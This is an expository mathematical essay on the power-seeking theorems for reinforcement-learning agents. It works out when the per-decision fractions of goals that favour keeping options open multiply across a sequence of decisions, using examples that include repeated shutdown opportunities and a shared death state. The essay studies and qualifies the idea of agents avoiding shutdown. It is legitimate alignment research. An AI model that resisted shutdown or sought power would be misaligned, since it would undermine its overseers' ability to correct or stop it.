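# When tendencies of optimal policies at single decisions combine across a sequence of decisions

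## What does a result about one decision say?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals often find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources or keeping several possible futures reachable. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012, both in words rather than mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave a mathematical version for reinforcement learning. It proved that in environments with certain symmetries, for most goals it is optimal to take the action that leaves more possible futures reachable.

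The theorems compare two actions at one decision. Agents usually face many decisions in a row, and a goal that favours keeping options open at one decision may favour giving them up at the next. How much of the tendency remains over a whole sequence is a separate question, and answering it requires understanding the one-decision result precisely, including what "most goals" means.

### Three outcomes and a waiting room

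The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the agent's aim as maximising cumulative reward over time, usually with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t.

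Alexander Turner's 2021 post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a small example. An agent begins in a start state with two actions. One leads to candy, and the other leads to a waiting room, from which the agent can go on to chocolate or to a hug. Candy, chocolate and hug are final states, which the agent never leaves. This MDP is deterministic and has three outcomes, where an outcome is a final state, or a cycle of states, in which the agent can remain forever. The action towards the waiting room is the *continue* action, because it keeps more outcomes reachable, and the action towards the candy is the *exit*.

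From the start state the agent has three possible courses. Each has a visit distribution, the discounted amount of time the policy spends in each state:

| Course | Start | Waiting room | Candy | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 | 0 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then chocolate | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| Continue, then hug | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

The entries in each row add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of a course is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

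Suppose the reward per step is 8 for candy, 10 for chocolate, 3 for the hug and 0 for the other two states. At γ = 0.5, taking the candy is worth 8 and continuing to chocolate is worth 5, so the agent should take the candy. At γ = 0.9, the values are 72 and 81, so it should continue. The two options are equal at γ = 0.8. Below that, the agent loses more by waiting an extra step than it gains from chocolate's higher reward.

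An average-optimal policy maximizes long-run average reward, so rewards met on the way do not count. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) describes this as the regime in which transient effects vanish. The three averages are 8, 10 and 3, so the agent continues. If the reward in the waiting room were −100, the average-optimal choice would stay the same, but a discounting agent would then need γ above 54/55 to continue.

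*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter standard, Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for all discount rates close enough to 1. In the candy example, the two standards differ only over ties. If candy and chocolate both give a reward of 10 and the waiting room gives none, both courses are average-optimal, but only the exit is Blackwell optimal, because the candy arrives one step sooner. Counting is simpler with average reward, because only the three outcomes matter.

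### Counting goals

There are infinitely many reward functions, and the share of them that favours an action depends on the probability distribution one places over them. For example, a distribution with all its weight on "be where the candy is" makes the exit certain. Turner and colleagues avoided this dependence by counting within small sets of reward functions called orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every function made by assigning its list of numbers to the states in a different order. With five states and five different numbers, the orbit has 5! = 120 members. A function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other four has an orbit of only five, because swapping equal numbers doesn't produce a new function.

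In their definition, an action beats another for "most" goals when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This comparison leaves out members for which the two actions are equally good. If both actions count as optimal for those members, the first action is optimal for at least half of every orbit.

This is a strong claim because it holds in every orbit, so no reward function has an orbit in which the majority goes the other way. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions. A distribution's orbit contains all its permuted versions, and a single reward function is the special case of a distribution that puts all its probability on that function. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same source, permutation does not change the distribution. Its orbit then has one member, and the claim about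 "most" becomes an ordinary claim about probability.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers what an agent with randomly generated final goals would do. The randomness represents our ignorance of those goals, so he requires that swapping values between outcomes leave the probability distribution unchanged, a property known as exchangeability. He also requires that every region of possible goals have nonzero probability. His agents move through finite decision trees and care only about the final outcome, while Turner's collect rewards from states along an endless trajectory.

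A proportion that holds within every orbit also gives a bound on probability, because an exchangeable distribution gives every member of an orbit the same weight. If at least two thirds of the goals in every orbit favour continuing, then a goal drawn from any exchangeable distribution favours continuing with probability at least two thirds.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge, though, that equal weighting is an assumption, and that people who design reward functions are more likely to write down some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more strongly. He imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would have it avoid shutdown, but the agent will shut down because it maximises its own values. He calls facts about permuted goals "motivationally inert".

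That seems right about a given agent. The theorems describe a population of goals, and we can't use them to predict anything about real agents without a further premise about how those agents get their goals. Turner has moved some way toward this view. In May 2023 he added a note to his 2021 post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". How single decisions combine is a question about the narrow technical claims, and it can be answered without settling the wider dispute.

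### The copy condition

The main result for a single decision at any discount rate is Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues. Collect all the visit distributions that the agent can produce by continuing, and all those it can produce by exiting. The proposition has two conditions:

1. The set for continuing contains a copy of the set for exiting. That is, some relabelling of the states, which swaps certain states in pairs and leaves the rest alone, turns every visit distribution on the exit side into one on the continue side.
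2. The agent cannot reach the states behind these two actions by way of some third action that leads elsewhere first.

Then for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1, continuing is optimal for most goals, in the sense of the vote. If the continue side also has a visit distribution outside the copy, and some reward function makes that distribution uniquely optimal, then the reverse claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

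The proof idea fits on one line. Write C(R) for the best value the agent can get by continuing when its reward function is R, E(R) for the best it can get by exiting, and φR for the reward function after the relabelling. Suppose exiting is strictly better under R. Then

C(φR) ≥ E(R) > C(R) ≥ E(φR).

The first step holds because the continue side contains a copy of everything on the exit side, and the relabelling moves the exit side's rewards onto that copy. The middle step is the supposition. The last step holds because the relabelling also moves the copy's rewards onto the exit side, and the copy was worth at most C(R). So the relabelling turns every goal that favours the exit into one that favours continuing. Relabelling twice restores the original goal, so two different exit goals cannot turn into the same continue goal. The exit goals in an orbit therefore cannot outnumber the continue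 goals. Condition 2 prevents the relabelling from improving some third action.

Having more outcomes on one side is not enough to satisfy the copy condition. The candy example, as it stands, has two outcomes for continuing and one for exiting, yet it fails the condition. The exit's visit distribution has two nonzero entries, 1 and γ/(1 − γ), while each distribution for continuing has three, so no relabelling can turn the exit's distribution into either of the others.

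The failure is also more than a technicality. A reward function with the values 0, 8, 10, 10 and 10 has an orbit of 20 members. When γ = 1/2, exiting is strictly better for 9 of them, continuing is strictly better for 7, and the two tie for 4, so exiting is better more often even though it is the smaller side. This happens because both continuing courses pass through the waiting room, where a low reward reduces the value of going on to either the chocolate or the hug.

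Either of two changes repairs the example. The first is to put a corridor in front of the candy, so that both sides take equally long. Swapping the corridor with the waiting room and the candy with the chocolate then gives the required copy, and the proposition applies at every discount rate. The second is to switch to average reward, as Theorem 6.13 in the same paper does. The steps along the way then don't affect the average, so only the sets of outcomes need comparing.

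Proposition 6.9 has a companion claim about power, which the paper measures, roughly, as the value an optimal agent can expect from a state, averaged over goals. An action can lead to more power and yet be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues give a small environment where this happens. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and in the limit as the discount rate approaches 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. The fractions that have to be combined across a sequence of decisions are the fractions of goals for which each action is optimal, not measures of power.

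### From one half to n/(n + 1)

"At least half" is a weak guarantee when one side has a single outcome and the other has thousands. The discussion at the end of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* left open whether the tendency is stronger when a million relabellings satisfy the theorem than when only one does. Turner gave an informal answer in his 2021 post, which he called a scaling law. If the continue side contains n separate copies of the exit side, then continuing is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved this as part of a broader theorem about decision procedures that need not be optimal.

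The candy example, with average reward, shows the whole argument. Give the outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do it:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Where it comes from | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | first exit goal | exit |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | first exit goal, candy and chocolate swapped | continue |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | first exit goal, candy and hug swapped | continue |
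| 10 | 0 | 5 | second exit goal | exit |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | second exit goal, candy and chocolate swapped | continue |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | second exit goal, candy and hug swapped | continue |

Each goal that favours the candy yields two goals that favour waiting, one for each swap. The resulting goals are all different. The two swaps cannot produce the same goal, because one leaves the top value on the chocolate and the other leaves it on the hug. The same swap cannot turn two different goals into the same one, because a swap can be undone. Four of the six goals, or 2/3, favour waiting.

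Permuting the values over all five states doesn't change the fraction. Average reward ignores the values at the start and the waiting room, and there are 20 ways to assign two of five different numbers to those states. For each of these, four of the six arrangements of the other three numbers favour continuing, so 80 of the 120 members do.

The same reasoning works for n copies. Turner and Tadepalli require that each of the n swaps turn every exit goal into a continue goal, that the swapped goals still belong to the class under consideration, and that the swapped goals all be distinct. The last condition holds when each swap leaves the other copies where they are. Let a be the number of members of an orbit for which exiting is strictly better, b the number for which continuing is strictly better, and t the number of ties. Then b ≥ na. Continuing is optimal for b + t of the a + b + t members,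 and because b + t is at least na, that share is at least n/(n + 1).

Ties can raise the share well above the bound. If the outcomes have values 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members. Continuing is optimal for all three, since at least one of the two tens can always be reached through the waiting room. Exiting is optimal for two of them. The shares for the two actions add up to more than 1, so subtracting the share for exiting from 1 does not give the share for continuing.

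The bound can also be slightly lower than the true share when exiting leads to several outcomes. Turner's example has 2 outcomes on one side and 51 on the other. Only 25 separate pairs fit into 51, so the theorem gives 25/26. A conjecture in the post would raise this to 51/53. When every outcome is a single final state and the agent is average-optimal, direct counting already gives 51/53. If there are no ties, the highest value is equally likely to fall on any of the 53 outcomes, and 51 of them are reachable only by continuing. In general, with m outcomes reachable only by continuing and k only by exiting, continuing is optimal for m/(m + k) of the goals in an orbit without ties, and for at least that share in any orbit.

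This number is the per-decision fraction, the share of goals for which continuing is optimal at one decision considered alone. The qualification "considered alone" matters because the fraction does not identify which goals favour continuing at that decision.

### The question about sequences

When there are two comparisons, it matters which goals make up the majority in each. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a better-connected room on the right, or shut down. For most goals, shutdown has less power than a state in the left room, and for most goals, that state has less power than one in the right room. In a footnote, they warn that this does not establish the whole ordering for most goals, because the members of an orbit for which the first comparison holds need not be those for which the second holds.

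Turner gave a similar warning about decisions in his early write-ups. If most goals favour keeping the future open in one situation, it does not follow that most goals favour it in most situations. In the scaling-law post, he withdrew part of this warning as too cautious. Suppose that for 99.99% of the variants of a goal, death is strictly worse than some outcome the agent can reach by staying alive. Then, for those same variants, avoiding death is optimal in every situation where the agent can still avoid it. The argument is sound, but it relies on the bad outcome being the same in every situation. It does not cover an agent that passes a series of exits leading to different outcomes, because one goal may rank the first exit last and the fifth exit first.

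For a sequence of decisions, the joint fraction is the share of goals for which continuing is optimal at every decision. On 12 August 2021 Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher who had commented on drafts of Turner's posts, asked whether, in general, the joint fraction can be computed from the fractions for each decision alone, or whether one also needs to know more about the environment.

The answer matters a great deal for shutdown, the case that made these theorems prominent. People who oversee a system would normally have many opportunities to switch it off, and avoiding shutdown once is different from avoiding it every time. With ten opportunities, suppose 2/3 of goals favour avoiding shutdown at each one. If multiplying the fractions is correct, about 1.7% of goals favour avoiding shutdown all ten times, and nearly every goal favours accepting it at some point. If instead the same third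 of goals favours accepting shutdown every time, the joint fraction is still 2/3. The per-decision fractions are the same in both cases. Shimi gave two small examples, one where multiplying gives the right answer and one where it does not, and left the proof for later.

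## When can the fractions be multiplied?

### Four outcomes and two exits

In Shimi's first example, an agent faces two decisions. At decision 1 it can exit to outcome A or continue to decision 2. There it can exit to B or continue again, which leaves C and D reachable. The transitions are deterministic and the agent is average-optimal.

Continuing at decision 1 keeps three outcomes reachable (B, C and D) and exiting leads to one, so the per-decision fraction is 3/4. Continuing at decision 2 keeps two outcomes reachable and exiting leads to one, so the fraction is 2/3. Shimi multiplied the fractions, reasoning that if continuing is optimal for 3/4 of goals at decision 1, and for 2/3 of those at decision 2, then it is optimal at both decisions for 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of goals.

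A direct count gives the same answer. Continuing both times is optimal exactly when the best of the four outcomes is C or D. If the four values are all different, each outcome is best for a quarter of the orbit, so C or D is best for half of it.

The two methods could have disagreed. The fraction 2/3 describes all goals, but the multiplication applies it only to the goals that continue at decision 1, and those could have differed from the rest in what they favour at decision 2. We can check this by sorting the 24 ways of assigning four different values to the outcomes. For goals that exit at decision 1, the entry for decision 2 shows what the agent should do if it started there.

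| | Continue at decision 2 | Exit at decision 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at decision 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Exit at decision 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The share that continues at decision 2 is 2/3 in both rows (12/18 in the upper row and 4/6 in the lower). Knowing what a goal favours at decision 1 therefore gives no information about what it favours at decision 2. The two events are independent, so the fractions can be multiplied.

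### The rule for longer sequences

Let C₀ be the set of outcomes reachable at the start, Cᵢ the set still reachable after i continuations, and Eᵢ the set that the agent reaches by exiting at decision i. Write |C| for the number of outcomes in a set C. The rule needs four assumptions:

- Transitions are deterministic, since chance can break the rule.
- The agent is average-optimal, and each outcome is a single final state.
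- No two outcomes have the same value.
- Each exit leads to outcomes that the agent cannot reach in any other way. Shared outcomes need separate treatment.

Under these assumptions Cᵢ₋₁ consists of Cᵢ and Eᵢ, with no overlap. The best outcome in Cᵢ₋₁ is equally likely to be any of its members, so the per-decision fraction is |Cᵢ|/|Cᵢ₋₁|. Multiplying the fractions for k decisions gives

|C₁|/|C₀| × |C₂|/|C₁| × … × |Cₖ|/|Cₖ₋₁| = |Cₖ|/|C₀|,

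because each numerator cancels against the next denominator.

The right-hand side is also the joint fraction. If continuing is optimal at decision 1, the best outcome in C₀ lies in C₁. If continuing is also optimal at decision 2, that outcome lies in C₂, and so on to Cₖ. Conversely, if the best outcome in C₀ lies in Cₖ, the agent would lose it by taking any exit, so continuing is optimal at every decision.

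The joint fraction depends only on the first and last sets of reachable outcomes. Suppose an agent starts with 24 reachable outcomes and ends with 6. The joint fraction is 1/4 whether the agent gives up 12 outcomes at decision 1 and 6 at decision 2 (1/2 × 1/2), 6 and then 12 (3/4 × 1/3), or one at each of 18 decisions.

The rule also covers decisions where neither action keeps more outcomes than the other. Shimi noted that a fork which splits the remaining outcomes in half contributes a factor of 1/2. In the four-outcome example, the path to C ends with a fork between C and D, so its fraction is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. The path to A takes only one decision but has the same fraction, because needing more decisions to reach an outcome doesn't make it less likely to be the best. If a decision has more than two actions, Eᵢ contains everything reachable through the actions other than continuing.

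Statisticians know this independence from the theory of records, where a record is a value higher than all the values before it. *Random Dirichlet series arising from records* (Peled, Peres and colleagues, 2015) describes Alfréd Rényi's result for independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The nth draw is a record with probability 1/n, independently of which other draws are records.

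In the example, the outcomes in reverse order are C, D, B, A. Exiting is optimal at decision 2 when B sets a record, meaning it is better than C and D, which has a chance of 1/3. Exiting is optimal at decision 1 when A sets a record, meaning it is better than the other three, which has a chance of 1/4. These events are independent, so the chance that neither happens is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

*Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) uses symmetry to derive the chance of a record, since each of the first j entries is equally likely to be the largest. For independent draws from the same distribution, this chance does not depend on what the distribution is. Likewise, if ties have probability zero, the joint fraction is the same whether goals assign similar values to most outcomes or much higher values to a few.

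### Lower bounds multiply too

The exact rule assumes that there are no ties. The one-decision theorem holds with or without ties, but it gives only the lower bound n/(n + 1). These lower bounds also multiply. If the theorem applies at each decision, with n₁ copies at decision 1, n₂ at decision 2, and so on, then the lower bound for the whole sequence is n₁/(n₁ + 1) × n₂/(n₂ + 1) × ⋯.

1. Take any orbit, and let G₁ be the goals in it for which continuing is optimal at decision 1. For these goals, the best value in C₁ is at least as high as the best value in E₁. By the theorem, G₁ contains at least n₁/(n₁ + 1) of the orbit.
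2. Take a goal in G₁ and permute its values among the outcomes in C₁ only. The best value in C₁ stays the same, and nothing in E₁ changes. The comparison at decision 1 therefore comes out as before, and the new goal is also in G₁.
3. At decision 2, the theorem's argument swaps the outcomes in E₂ with copies of them in C₂. All of these outcomes belong to C₁, so by step 2 the swaps turn goals in G₁ into other goals in G₁. The theorem therefore applies with G₁ as the whole population, and continuing is optimal at decision 2 for at least n₂/(n₂ + 1) of G₁.
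4. Let G₂ be the goals that continue at both decisions. Permutations within C₂ leave both comparisons unchanged, so the same argument works at decision 3, and at every later decision.

The joint fraction is therefore at least n₁/(n₁ + 1) × n₂/(n₂ + 1) × …, with one factor for each decision.

Step 3 applies the theorem to G₁, which is not a complete orbit because swapping the values of A and C can take a goal out of it. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this, since they require only that the swapped goals stay in the class under consideration. This allowance isn't needed for a single decision.

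The bounds can be lower than the exact fraction when exits lead to several outcomes, as they can at a single decision. Suppose there are nine outcomes, and two exits that lead to two outcomes each. At decision 1, the agent compares seven outcomes with two. Three copies of the exit's two outcomes fit into the seven, so the bound is 3/4. At decision 2, the agent compares five outcomes with two. Two copies fit, so the bound is 2/3. The product of the bounds is 1/2, while the exact joint fraction for goals without ties is 5/9.

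The bounds multiply in every orbit, but the actual fractions may not if the orbit has ties. For example, there are 12 ways to assign the values 10, 5, 5 and 0 to Shimi's four outcomes, and each is a different goal. Continuing is optimal at decision 1 for the 9 goals in which A does not have the 10. At decision 2, continuing is also optimal for 9 of the 12 goals. The product of these fractions is 9/16, but the joint fraction is 1/2, because the best outcome is C or D for only 6 of the 12 goals.

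The discrepancy comes from the three goals in which A has the 10. The values left for B, C and D are then 5, 5 and 0, so B can at most tie for best, and continuing is optimal at decision 2 for all three goals. These goals raise the fraction at decision 2 from 2/3 to 3/4, but their optimal policies have already exited at decision 1. Of the nine goals for which continuing is optimal at decision 1, six, or 2/3, also make it optimal at decision 2. Multiplying the fractions measured in this orbit therefore gives too high an answer, while multiplying the guaranteed bounds, 3/4 and 2/3, gives the right one.

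### Which outcome is best, and how good it is

The goals that continue at decision 1 tend to place a high value on something in C₁, since otherwise they would have favoured A, so they are not a random sample. Suppose the value of each outcome is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best of B, C and D is then worth 0.75 on average across all goals, 0.8 among goals that continue at decision 1, and 0.6 among goals that exit there. If B were more likely to be the best of the three when the best value was high, the goals that continued at decision 1 would exit more often at decision 2 than goals in general, and the fractions would not multiply.

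Exchangeability rules this out. Exchanging the values of B and C turns the event that B is the best outcome in C₁ and has a value of at least x into the same event for C. The two events are therefore equally probable, and the same holds for D. So, for any x, if the best value in C₁ is at least x, each of the three outcomes has a one-third probability of being the best, ignoring ties. This is also true for any fixed value of A, because the exchange doesn't change it. The comparison at decision 1 depends only on the value of A and the best value in C₁, so it gives no information about which outcome in C₁ is best.

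Economists have studied the same property in models of consumer choice. *Invariance of the distribution of the maximum* (Fosgerau, Lindberg and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of people who each pick their favourite lunch restaurant. The property holds if satisfaction has the same distribution among the customers of every restaurant. The paper notes that this is equivalent to saying that which alternative is best is independent of how good it is, and that the property holds when the values are independent draws from the same distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker condition because it allows the values to be correlated. Under exchangeability, the fractions still multiply even if some goals rate every outcome high and others rate every outcome low.

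Even exchangeability is not necessary. For a broad family of distributions, Fosgerau and colleagues prove that the property holds for the full set of alternatives and every subset if and only if the cumulative distribution functions of the individual values are powers of one another. In one of their applications, firms compete for a prize, and each scientist they employ produces one idea, with the values of all ideas drawn from the same distribution. A firm's chance of having the best idea equals its share of the scientists, and which firm wins is independent of how good the winning idea is.

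The same arithmetic works for sequences of decisions if the telescoping rule uses total weights in place of numbers of outcomes. Suppose the value of A is distributed like the best of four draws, while B, C and D get one draw each. The fraction for decision 1 falls from 3/4 to 3/7, since three of the seven draws belong to C₁. The fraction for decision 2 is still 2/3. The product is 2/7, the share of the draws that belong to C and D.

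With other distributions it can fail, even if the values are independent. Take a shorter tree in which continuing twice leads only to C. Let A always be worth 5, let B be worth 9 or 1 with equal probability, and let C be worth 6 or 4 with equal probability:

| B | C | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | continue | exit |
| 9 | 4 | continue | exit |
| 1 | 6 | continue | continue |
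| 1 | 4 | exit | continue |

The product of the per-decision fractions, 3/4 and 1/2, is 3/8, but only 1/4 of the goals continue at both decisions. Most of the goals that continue at decision 1 do so because B is worth 9, and those goals exit at decision 2.

If the weights are unequal, multiplying the fractions for the single decisions may give the wrong fraction for the sequence, even when each one is correct. The objection to equal weighting is therefore more serious for a sequence than for a single decision.

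### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce made multiplication of this kind an axiom in work published in 1957 and 1959. His subject was a person whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Write p(a, A) for the probability of choosing alternative a from a set A, and p(B, A) for the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in a smaller set B. Luce's choice axiom requires that, for every a in B,

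p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, read the formula as a choice in two stages, in which the person first selects B from A and then selects a from B. They show that the axiom is equivalent to a version for nested sets. For the sets in a sequence of decisions, that version is

p(C₂, C₀) = p(C₂, C₁) × p(C₁, C₀),

which is the product rule for two decisions.

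Luce also showed that if each alternative in any pair has some chance of being chosen, the axiom holds if and only if every alternative has a fixed positive weight and people choose alternatives from any set with probabilities proportional to their weights. Equal weights give the fractions |Cᵢ|/|Cᵢ₋₁|, while unequal weights give fractions like the 3/7 in the example with four draws for A.

For Luce, the axiom was a hypothesis about behaviour, which a chooser might violate. It became the basis of the multinomial logit, a standard statistical model that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, describe as extensively used in economics. An optimal agent with a given goal, by contrast, does not choose at random, except perhaps to break ties. The probabilities in a sequence of decisions reflect an observer's ignorance of the goal, and the product rule follows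 from exchangeability, not from an assumption about how the agent chooses.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also proved a version without the requirement that every alternative have some chance of being chosen. In this version, a chooser satisfies the axiom if and only if it first narrows the set to the alternatives that are best under some fixed preference, and then chooses among those by weight. For random goals, this covers cases where all goals agree on part of the ranking. Suppose every goal ranks A below the other three outcomes, and the ranking of those three is random. A is never chosen when another outcome is available, so only the other three count. The fraction is then 1 at decision 1 and 2/3 at decision 2, and the joint fraction is their product, 2/3.

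### What happens over many decisions

Suppose an agent passes k exits, each leading to a single outcome of its own, and N outcomes are still reachable after the last one. There are N + k outcomes in total, so the joint fraction is N/(N + k). With N = 100:

| Exits (k) | Fraction at the first decision | Fraction at the last decision | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
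| 100 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

At every decision in the table, at least 99% of goals favour continuing. But with 1,000 exits, more than 90% of goals favour leaving at one of them. A different set of goals favours each exit, and each set contains 1/(N + k) of the total. The sets don't overlap, so their shares add up.

In general, continuing throughout is optimal for more than half of goals only if more outcomes remain at the end than the exits lead to in total. If the number of final outcomes is fixed, enough exits will always bring the fraction down to half or less, but this can take many exits when that number is large. With a million final outcomes, 1,000 exits that each lead to one outcome reduce the joint fraction only to 0.999.

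Rényi's result also shows that exiting is rarely optimal for a typical goal. If we treat each decision as a fresh start, the expected number of decisions at which exiting is optimal is the sum of the chances at the separate decisions. For 100 final outcomes and 1,000 exits, this is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/1,100, or about 2.4. An observer who placed such agents at randomly chosen decisions would see them continue 99.8% of the time. This is compatible with a joint fraction of 9% because a single exit ends the sequence.

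The fraction is 100/101 at the last decision but closer to 1 at earlier decisions, because the agent still has more outcomes ahead of it. Raising 100/101 to the power of 1,000 therefore gives too low a result, about 0.00005, which is off by a factor of roughly 1,900.

The same point applies to the earlier case of ten opportunities for shutdown. For the fraction to be 2/3 every time, each shutdown must lead to a third of the outcomes still reachable. If 1,024 outcomes remain after the tenth decision, there must have been 59,049 at the start, and the first shutdown must lead to 19,683 of them. Switching off a system seems unlikely to have so many different results. If each shutdown leads to just one outcome and two outcomes remain at the end, the fraction is 11/12 at the first decision and falls to 2/3 only at the last. The joint fraction is then 2/12, about 17% instead of 1.7%. Even that figure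 assumes that the ten shutdowns lead to ten different outcomes.

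## What happens when several decisions lead to the same outcome?

If people can switch a system off on any of ten days, all ten shutdowns may leave it in the same final state. Shimi's second example has this structure. The agent again faces two decisions, but both exits now lead to the same outcome, which he called death. If the agent continues both times, it can reach C or D, as before.

There are now three outcomes. Continuing at both decisions is optimal exactly when C or D is the best of the three. If the three values are all different, this holds for 4 of the 6 ways of assigning them, so the joint fraction is 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the example with separate exits.

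In both examples, the agent can reach one outcome by exiting and three by continuing at decision 1, and one by exiting and two by continuing at decision 2. These counts alone don't determine the joint fraction, which also depends on whether the two exits lead to the same outcome.

### Four ways to count the fractions

A third of the goals rank death first. An average-optimal agent with such a goal doesn't care which exit it takes, so at decision 1 both actions are optimal. This kind of tie occurs even when no two outcomes have the same value, and the per-decision fraction depends on how one treats it:

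| Method of counting | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death counts as two different outcomes | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Some optimal policy continues | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Every optimal policy continues | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| A fair coin settles ties | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/9 |

Only "some optimal policy continues" gives the correct product. Counting death as two outcomes describes a different environment, in which a goal could value dying at decision 1 more than dying at decision 2. Death is then best for half of the goals instead of a third.

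The last three methods use the right three outcomes and differ only over ties. Under all of them the joint fraction is 2/3, because a goal that ranks death first has to exit at decision 2 at the latest. What differs is the population that arrives at decision 2:

- If continuing counts whenever some optimal policy does it, every goal continues at decision 1. All goals arrive at decision 2, and 2/3 of them continue.
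- If continuing counts only when every optimal policy does it, the goals that continue at decision 1 are those that rank C or D first. All of these also continue at decision 2, so the correct second factor is 1.
- With the coin, half of the goals that rank death first continue at decision 1. The goals that arrive at decision 2 are 5/6 of the total, and 4/5 of them continue.

Multiplying always works if the second factor is the share among the goals whose optimal policies reach decision 2. This share equals the share among all goals when the exits are separate, so one can work it out from decision 2 alone, but the two shares can differ when decisions lead to the same outcome.

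The proof for separate exits relied on the fact that swapping the values of two outcomes beyond decision 1 did not affect the comparison there. This symmetry fails in the death example. If C is worth 10, D is worth 5 and death is worth 3, only continuing is optimal at decision 1, but swapping the values of C and death makes exiting equally good. The comparison at decision 1 therefore depends on which later outcome is best, whereas multiplying the fractions requires the two to be independent.

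Counting an action as optimal when at least one optimal policy takes it discards that information, because every goal meets this criterion at decision 1. Turner and colleagues use the same criterion to define the probability that an action is optimal in a given state.

### Counting what the agent gives up

This way of counting works beyond the death example. Let Cᵢ again be the set of outcomes still reachable after i continuations, and let Lᵢ be the set of outcomes the agent gives up by continuing at decision i, which are those that the exit leads to but no later decision does. Continuing at decision i is optimal when the best value in Cᵢ is at least as high as the best value in Lᵢ. Outcomes that the exit shares with Cᵢ make no difference, because the agent can still reach them later.

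If the values are all different, the per-decision fraction is |Cᵢ|/(|Cᵢ| + |Lᵢ|). The exits may lead to some of the same outcomes, but the sets Lᵢ are disjoint from one another because an agent cannot give up the same outcome twice. Lᵢ is also disjoint from Cᵢ, which restores the symmetry. The telescoping rule therefore still holds, and the joint fraction is |Cₖ|/|C₀|. The multiplied lower bounds also hold, provided that the copies fitted into Cᵢ are copies of Lᵢ and not of everything the exit leads to.

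For exits that lead to a mixture of shared and separate outcomes, Shimi advised leaving out the shared outcomes at any decision where both actions can reach them, and then multiplying as usual. This rule can be read in two ways. Suppose the exit at decision 1 leads to a fork between death and A, the exit at decision 2 leads to death, and continuing twice leads to C or D. C or D is the best of the four outcomes for half of the goals, so the joint fraction is 1/2.

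| Treatment of death at decision 1 | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out on the exit side only | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Leave it out on both sides | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |

Death has to stay on the continue side because continuing at decision 1 is optimal for goals that rank death first. Leaving death out on both sides sorts goals by the best of A, C and D, so a goal that ranks death first and A second counts as exiting at decision 1, even though continuing is also optimal for it. Shimi's calculation for the death example correctly left death out on the exit side only. That example could not have revealed the mistake of leaving it out on both sides, because the fraction at decision 1 is 1 either way.

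Decisions can also share large groups of outcomes. Turner and colleagues suggest that when a robot moves through a room with a vase, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because the robot can do more while the vase is whole. Suppose the robot passes the vase ten times, and every outcome with a broken vase has a matching one with the vase intact. At each of the first nine passes, leaving the vase intact keeps every outcome reachable, since the robot can still break it later. At the tenth pass, leaving it intact rules out half of the outcomes, so the joint fraction is 1/2.

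Comparing the sizes of the two sides would give 2/3 at each of the first nine passes and 1/2 at the last, for a product of about 1.3%, which is far too low. But the correct answer doesn't show that robots tend to spare vases either, because half of the goals require breaking the vase by the end, even though none requires breaking it at any of the first nine passes.

### One death state and many decisions

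A shared outcome can make the result for a sequence much stronger. Suppose every exit leads to the same death state, and N other outcomes remain reachable throughout. The per-decision fraction is 1 at every decision except the last, where it is N/(N + 1), so the joint fraction is N/(N + 1) for any number of decisions.

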